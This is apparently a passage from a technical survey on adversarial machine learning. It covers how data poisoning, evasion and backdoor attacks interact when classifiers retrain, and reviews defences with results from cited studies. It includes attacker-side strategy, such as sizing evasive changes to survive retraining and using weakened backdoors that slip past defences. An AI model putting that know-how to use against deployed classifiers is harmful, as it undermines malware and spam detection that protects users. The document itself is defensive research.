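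Whoever labels the training data can also detect the poison. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, built harmless Android apps that each contained 10 features from a malicious target. They submitted these to VirusTotal, which flagged as malicious 11% of those based on apps it still considered harmless. The flagged apps would enter the training set labeled as malicious, which works against the attacker. Using fewer of the target's features in each app would probably reduce the number flagged, but the attacker would then need more poisoned apps to move the boundary as far.

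### Evasion prepared on a model that retraining replaces

Poisoning takes effect only after the defender retrains, and retraining also changes the model that the attacker has studied. If the attacker prepared an evasive input against the old classifier, that classifier is now just a surrogate for the new one, so the input may fail even if the poison has weakened the new model.

Suciu and colleagues measured how much can be lost when the surrogate and the victim differ. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and tried to make them read each altered digit as a particular wrong one, with 100 attempts in each test:

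| Surrogate | Success on the surrogate | Success on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own network | 80% | 80% |
| Trained on 70% of the victim's data | 93% | 18% |
| A fifth of the victim's data replaced by similar images | 96% | 19% |
| One hidden layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Half as many neurons in some layers | 82% | 20% |

The third row is closest to a retraining loop in which a defender replaces a fifth of the old data with new data. The attacker would have believed 96% of the attempts had worked, when only 19% had. These figures don't show how much of the drop comes from the change in data, since retraining a network from a different random start can also change its weaknesses. Poison might have made the evasion easier, but the victim's data contained none.

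Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain when an evasive change prepared on one model works on another. For a small change of size $\varepsilon$, measured as a total distance, they show that the victim's loss rises by about

$$\varepsilon \, \lVert \nabla \ell \rVert \cos\phi$$

where $\lVert \nabla \ell \rVert$ is the length of the gradient of the victim's loss, and $\phi$ is the angle between that gradient and the surrogate's. The attack works best when the victim is sensitive to changes and the two gradients point the same way.

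Retraining can change the angle, as in the spam filter example. The original weights were 3 for sales words and −4 for work words, so the most efficient change of 1 unit removes 0.6 sales words per hundred and adds 0.8 work words, which lowers the score by 5. Suppose retraining changes the weights to 5 and 0, so that the filter ignores work words. The gradient has the same length as before, but $\cos\phi$ is now 0.6, so the same change lowers the score by only 3. If retraining instead changes the weights to 3 and 4, so that work words count as a sign of spam, the change raises the score by 1.4.

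Poisoning can affect both parts of the formula. If it makes the new model more sensitive but turns its gradient away from the old model's, an evasion prepared earlier may become more or less effective. This might be one reason the same poisoning method helped some of the malware attacks and hurt others, though nobody measured the gradients in those experiments.

However, Demontis and colleagues found that evasion attacks often transferred even when they trained the surrogate and victim on entirely separate images of the digits 8 and 9. Simple surrogates, kept from overfitting by a penalty during training, generally worked best. They were about as useful when the attacker had only a fifth of the surrogate data. The main findings also held for Android malware.

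The two studies differ in ways that could explain the gap. Suciu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier chose one particular wrong class out of nine, whereas with only two classes, any error is a success. Their method also uses few changes to move a digit across the decision boundary. Demontis and colleagues used the full budget to push each input as far into the wrong class as possible, and they note that these high-confidence attacks transfer better.

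An attacker who wants an evasion to survive retraining should therefore use a larger change than is needed to evade the old model. But larger changes also made malware look unusual to CADE, so making an evasion more likely to survive retraining can also make it easier to detect.

Demontis and colleagues found that simple surrogates are generally best for preparing evasion attacks, but that poison transfers best from a surrogate about as complex as the victim. An attacker who uses one surrogate for both may have to accept a weaker version of one attack, and training two surrogates takes more work.

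Changes in the training data can undo the poison too. The poisoning attack in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* builds its poison from harmless items that resemble the target, and relies partly on those originals being in the victim's training set. Against an Android malware detector, it succeeded 50% of the time when the attacker knew all the training data and 27% when the attacker knew a tenth of it. A defender who drops old items at each retraining could remove some of those originals.

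The attacker can avoid using an outdated model by waiting until the defender has retrained and then preparing the evasion on the new version. The combined attackers in the graph study had this advantage because they carried out the evasion after the poisoned network had finished training. Outside an experiment, the attacker needs new queries or a new surrogate after each retraining, and has to evade the classifier before the next retraining.

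## Defences that take account of both attacks

An evasive input helps a later attacker only if it enters the training data with the wrong label and moves the decision boundary near that attacker's target. A defender can prevent this by blocking any one of these steps, which is usually easier than building a classifier that nobody can evade. Defences built into training are harder to combine, because making a classifier resist evasion can make it either more or less vulnerable to poisoning.

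### Breaking the retraining loop

| Measure | What it prevents | What it costs | How an attacker can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from an independent source | Wrong labels | A second detector, or experts' time | Practise on that source too |
| Waiting before labelling | Wrong labels | A classifier that lags behind | Stay undetected for longer |
| Records of where data came from | Poison staying in the training set | Storage, privacy and extra retraining | Use a new source for each item |
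| Limits on each source | One source supplying enough poison | Too few examples from large honest sources | Control many sources |
| Review near the boundary | Undetected evasion and wrong labels | Reviewers' time | Move items deeper into the harmless class |

Independent labels are the most direct remedy, since disguised malware with correct labels generally improved the classifier in Košťál and Jureček's experiments. Waiting also reduces wrong labels, because evidence often arrives late. For example, a customer may not report a fraudulent invoice until weeks after the filter delivered it. To keep the classifier from falling too far behind, the defender can add items labelled malicious at once and delay only those labelled harmless, since wrong "harmless" labels cause the classifier to let more malicious items through. But recent items in the training data will then be mostly malicious,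 which may increase false alarms.

Limits on each source work only if the defender applies them within each domain. In the invoice example, evasive items at a score of 1.9 have to make up 21% of harmless invoices, which is only about 1% of all harmless mail. One sender could therefore supply all the poison under a limit of 2% of all harmless mail per sender, while a limit of 2% of harmless invoices would force the attacker to use at least 11 senders. Spammers who control many compromised accounts could still manage that. The limit can also hurt honest senders. If one accounting firm sends a fifth of all genuine invoices, the filter will learn from too few of the firm's invoices and may start to block its mail.

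Records of where each training item came from let a defender who finds one poisoned item trace others from the same source, though they don't keep poison out. Suppose the training set contains 300 poisoned items from one sender, and an expert checks a random 1% of the data. The expert has a $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, chance of seeing at least one of them. The defender can then remove or relabel everything from that sender and retrain.

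Reviewing items near the boundary catches poison that barely evaded the classifier. There is some evidence that such poison is especially powerful. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), a study of backdoors, attributes a strong influence on the model to poisoned samples near the boundary, and its attack succeeded at least 90% of the time while lowering ordinary accuracy by less than 0.5%. The defender should also check a random sample, in case the attacker has moved items deeper into the harmless class.

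Classifiers that update continuously can't wait for an expert. *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González, 2019) tested two automatic defences on handwritten digits. The first ignores a labelled item if the classifier currently gives that label a probability below 10%. Without this defence, an attacker who supplied 10% of the data raised the error rate between sixes and nines from 12% to 25%, with little effect on overall error. The defence completely removed this increase. If the threshold is too high, though, the classifier rejects items that it needs to adapt to genuine change.

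This rule suits poison whose label contradicts the classifier's prediction, but poison from the retraining loop has labels that agree with it. In the example with one score, the classifier gives an evasive item with a score of 1.0 a 98% probability of being harmless. The rule would accept that item if it were wrongly labelled harmless and reject it if it were correctly labelled harmful, so it would discard the data needed to correct the classifier.

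The second defence combines a fast-learning classifier with a slow-learning one and adjusts their weights using 200 trusted examples. During an attack on overall accuracy, the fast classifier's weight fell from 0.92 to 0.08, which limited the damage from a sudden burst of poisoned data. An attacker who adds poisoned data slowly could eventually corrupt both classifiers. An attack on one domain might also go undetected because too few of the trusted examples come from that domain. If 5% were invoices, for example, there would be only 10.

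### Why a defence against one attack can affect the other

Defences that change how a classifier learns can change its response to attacks they were not designed for. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) calls this an unintended interaction. Waheed and colleagues surveyed 11 software libraries for testing models and found none that could measure such effects across different risks, so they built one. In a 2023 survey, Duddu and colleagues conjectured that these interactions arise from overfitting and memorisation. Backdoors plausibly fit this conjecture, since a model has to learn a strong rule from a few unusual examples.

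*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) gives two reasons why defences conflict. One defence may remove something that another relies on, or a later defence may undo an earlier one's changes. For example, adversarial training can weaken a backdoor that a model's owner planted as a watermark to prove ownership. The paper classes defences against evasion and poisoning as compatible, because both suppress unusual inputs. Experiments on backdoors have given conflicting answers.

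### Adversarial training and backdoors

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, added a small patch to some training images from the attacker's target class and left the labels correct. They then trained networks on this data with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training made evasion harder but the backdoor more successful:

| Dataset | Accuracy under evasion, ordinary → adversarial training | Backdoor success, ordinary → adversarial training |
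|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% → 93.4% | 17.2% → 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% → 48.9% | 64.1% → 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% → 18.4% | 3.9% → 65.4% |

A certified defence had the same side effect. On MNIST, it raised the backdoor's success from 36.3% to 92.4%.

Their explanation is that a patch is a robust feature that strongly predicts the target class, so a network that has stopped using brittle features relies more on the patch. In Tao and colleagues' statistical model, for example, adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 makes the weak features useless. But if a trigger changes a feature from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.6 remains after the defender moves each value by 0.2 in the worst direction. The network can still learn the trigger, and has less other evidence to use.

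One trigger only removed the blue from a few pixels. Weng and colleagues regard this as a brittle feature, yet adversarial training raised the trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. The size of the change may explain this better than its appearance, since setting a blue value to zero can far exceed the defender's budget of 8/255.

Adversarial training also seemed to affect defences against backdoors. One filter removes training images that produce unusual activity inside a network. With adversarial training, the share of removed CIFAR-10 images that were poisoned fell from 81.6% to 50.1%. Another defence reconstructs possible triggers and trains the network to ignore them. It cut the success rate of a complex trigger to 39.3% on an ordinary network and to 1.2% on an adversarially trained one. However, the ordinary networks were trained on poisoned images with false labels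 and the adversarially trained ones on poisoned images with correct labels, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) replied in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that the trade-off depends on which changes the defender trains against and how large they are. When they trained against small changes to pixel values, a patch trigger succeeded more often as the limit on these changes rose to 12/255, consistent with what Weng and colleagues had found. At 16/255, the trigger's success rate fell close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary images was only about 70%.

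Training against small shifts in the positions of pixels worked much better, cutting the patch's success from 100% to 3% with 84% accuracy on ordinary images. Gao and colleagues suggest that the shifts distort the patch. Random shifts left the patch's success at 45%, with about the same accuracy. For a faint pattern blended into the whole image, training against small pixel changes worked better. It cut the pattern's success from 98% to 5%, while training against shifts left it at about 80%.

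Since a defender doesn't know the trigger in advance, Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of training. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%, and one trigger still succeeded 22.9% of the time. A defender with some clean data could keep more accuracy on CIFAR-10 by repairing the network after training, which left accuracy at 88.2% and average attack success at 7.8%.

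This reply shows that adversarial training can stop many backdoors. But Gao and colleagues don't report accuracy under evasion attacks, so their results don't show that one network can resist both kinds of attack. Their combined training also used a pixel budget of 2/255, a quarter of what Weng and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

### Training on simulated poison

In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues adapt adversarial training to poisoning. At each training step, they divide a batch of images into stand-in targets and stand-in poison. They alter the poison so that training on it would make the network misclassify the targets. Then they train the network on both groups with the correct labels.

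They tested this on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who altered 1% of the images to make the network misclassify one chosen image. The victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network:

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% |
| Adversarial training against evasion | 5% | 77.8% |
| Training on simulated poison | 10% | 88.6% |
| Filter based on internal activity | 0% | 92.1% |

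Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the difference between 5% and 10% is one trial. The filter also had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers gave it the exact number of poisoned images.

Here, adversarial training against evasion protected the network from poison, whereas it had made Weng and colleagues' patches more effective. The results may differ because this poison changed each pixel by at most 16/255, so adversarial training made the network insensitive to much of it.

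Patches required a different version of the defence. Geiping and colleagues pasted pieces of other training images into the stand-in poison and targets, which reduced the success of a noisy patch from 70% to 26% and of a logo from 80% to 26%, with little change in accuracy. Searching for the most harmful patch at each step took about six hours instead of 17 minutes and was less effective, with success rates of 63% for the noisy patch and 80% for the logo. The main experiments measured poisoning and ordinary accuracy but not evasion, so they don't show whether this training also makes a network harder to evade.

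### Later evidence on the trade-off

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) describes the trade-off as the general observation of several studies, including the one by Weng and colleagues. But *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) reports a case where adversarial training helped against both attacks. A backdoor succeeded every time on poisoned networks with ordinary training, but at most 5% of the time on poisoned networks with adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks also misclassified only 9% to 19% of test inputs under evasion.

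*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes a backdoor called Grond. Adversarial training made evasion harder but did not weaken Grond on any of three network designs, even though Grond's trigger is itself a kind of evasive change that the training might be expected to remove. The size of a trigger therefore can't fully explain whether adversarial training weakens a backdoor. Together, these results don't show a general trade-off between resisting evasion and resisting poisoning, or general protection against both, so a defender has to test the particular combination.

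*Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) shows that an attacker can weaken the link between a trigger and the target class without removing the backdoor. Leading defences consistently failed against these weakened backdoors. Even if a trigger succeeds only 5% of the time after adversarial training, the backdoor may still be there, and an attacker might make it work by adding an evasive change. Abad and colleagues had already found alternative triggers for backdoors that defences seemed to have removed.

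### Defences tested against both attacks

In *Defense against Joint Poisoning and Evasion Attacks* (2024), ul Abdeen, Roy and colleagues designed a single defence against both attacks for energy-management software that sends commands to solar panels and batteries. A detector predicts each command from local conditions and raises an alarm if the actual command differs by more than a threshold. An evader sends false commands that stay within the threshold, while a poisoner corrupts the past commands that the detector learns from.

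The usual way to fit such a detector is to minimise squared errors, which gives wildly false records a lot of influence. The defence instead uses a loss that grows more slowly for large errors:

$$f(z) = \begin{cases} z^2/2 & \text{if } |z| \le \lambda \\ \lambda\,(|z| - \lambda/2) & \text{if } |z| > \lambda \end{cases}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, an error of 10 counts as 9.5 instead of 50. The defender chooses λ and the alarm threshold together, to minimise detection errors on 200 trusted, labelled examples. This ties the defence against poisoning to the task of catching evasion. These are the accuracies when 30% of the other training records were poisoned, with each attack's strength given as the percentage change to the true commands:

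| Poisoning | Evasion | Ordinary detector | Joint defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 81.5% | 82.8% |
| 100% | 40% | 71.1% | 83.6% |
| 40% | 100% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 83.5% | 92.9% |

Stronger poisoning lowered the ordinary detector's performance by about 10 points whether evasion was weak or strong, so these four rows show no sign of an interaction. The joint defence prevented nearly all of that loss. Weak evasion remained hard to detect because it changes commands less. The joint defence also helped much less when only 10% of the records were poisoned, adding 2.6 points under the strongest poisoning and weakest evasion.

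Attacks made up 20% of the trusted examples. If the test data had the same mix, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 80% of the time, which is close to the headline result of 83.6% and above the 71.1% it is compared with. The study reports no results without attacks, so readers can't tell how much damage each attack did by itself. The defence also depends on trusted labels, which a retraining loop may not provide.

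The combined detector in *A Tale of Evil Twins* gained less. It joins two existing methods. One searches a model for possible triggers, and the other blends a suspicious input with a harmless one and checks whether the model's confidence stays unusually high. The combined version attaches a suspected trigger to the harmless image and repeats the blending in different proportions. The model's confidence stays high throughout if both images carry a trigger, but varies if only one does. This improved the detector's F1 in every case, but by less than 0.2, and least for small triggers. The attacker had prepared for the two separate methods but not for the combined one, so an attacker who knew about it might erase even this gain.

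Testing a defence against each attack separately can also miss their combination. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) measures how often a backdoor succeeds on images with the trigger and how accurately the classifier labels evasive images. Neither measure would reveal an attack like AdvTrojan, which works mainly when the same image contains both the trigger and an evasive perturbation.

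For graph classifiers, adding a second defence can weaken the first. In *The Defender's Dilemma*, Sazonov, Lukyanov and Meleshin (2024) combined defences against evasion with an anti-poisoning filter that deletes links between dissimilar nodes before training. Without an attack, the combination did no particular harm and sometimes improved accuracy. Against one attack at a time, the two defences together did significantly worse than the one designed for that attack.

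They prove part of the reason why filtering a graph first can weaken adversarial training. Suppose a graph has 10,000 links and the defender trains against changes to 5% of them, or 500 links. If the filter first deletes 2,000 links, the same 5% allows only 400 changes. Training then covers fewer and different changes than a real evader can make. One remedy they suggest is to allow more changes during training, perhaps 10% to resist an attack of 5%.

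The proof doesn't establish how much this mismatch reduces accuracy, and it covers only link changes and filters that delete links. None of the experiments tested one defence against both attacks at once, so a defender who faces both can't tell from these results whether one defence would be better than two.

### Measuring all four cases in each domain

To test a joint defence on a classifier that retrains regularly, a tester can obtain the four measurements for an interaction like this:

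1. Set aside test inputs from each domain, with trusted labels from outside the retraining loop.
2. Measure the old classifier's errors on these inputs, both unaltered and altered.
3. Retrain twice with the defence in place, once on clean new data and once on the same data plus simulated poison.
4. Prepare new altered inputs against each retrained classifier, using the same budget.
5. Calculate the interaction in each domain, and repeat the training to estimate the noise.

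The clean retraining matters because new data changes a classifier even when nobody poisons it. Comparing only the old classifier with the poisoned one would mix the effect of the new data with that of the poison. Suciu and colleagues' transfer results suggest that reusing old evasive inputs would also make the new classifier look safer than it is. The simulated attacker should know about the defence too. Geiping and colleagues found that the best way to attack their own defence was to prepare the poison on a surrogate trained with it.

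Here is an invented result for a spam filter. Each cell gives the share of malicious messages that the filter delivers, first unaltered and then altered:

| Domain | Share of malicious messages | Old filter | Retrained on clean data | Retrained on poisoned data | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 5% | 5%, 24% | 4%, 20% | 6%, 70% | +48 points |
| Everything else | 95% | 5%, 24% | 4%, 20% | 4%, 18% | −2 points |
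| All messages | 100% | 5%, 24% | 4%, 20% | 4.1%, 20.6% | +0.5 points |

After retraining on poisoned data, the filter delivers 70% of altered malicious invoices, up from 24%. The bottom row suggests an improvement, because the share delivered across all altered malicious messages fell from 24% to 20.6%. Testing the invoices without alterations would also have missed the problem, since the filter delivers only 6% of those.

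The tester needs enough examples from each domain. With 500 malicious invoices, the interaction of 48 points would have a standard error of about 3 points if the four measurements were independent. With 50, it would be about 10 points, so the tester could detect an interaction this large but not one of 10 points. The attacker may also choose a narrower domain than the tester did, such as invoices that imitate one supplier. The average for all invoices could then hide the failure, as the overall score does here.
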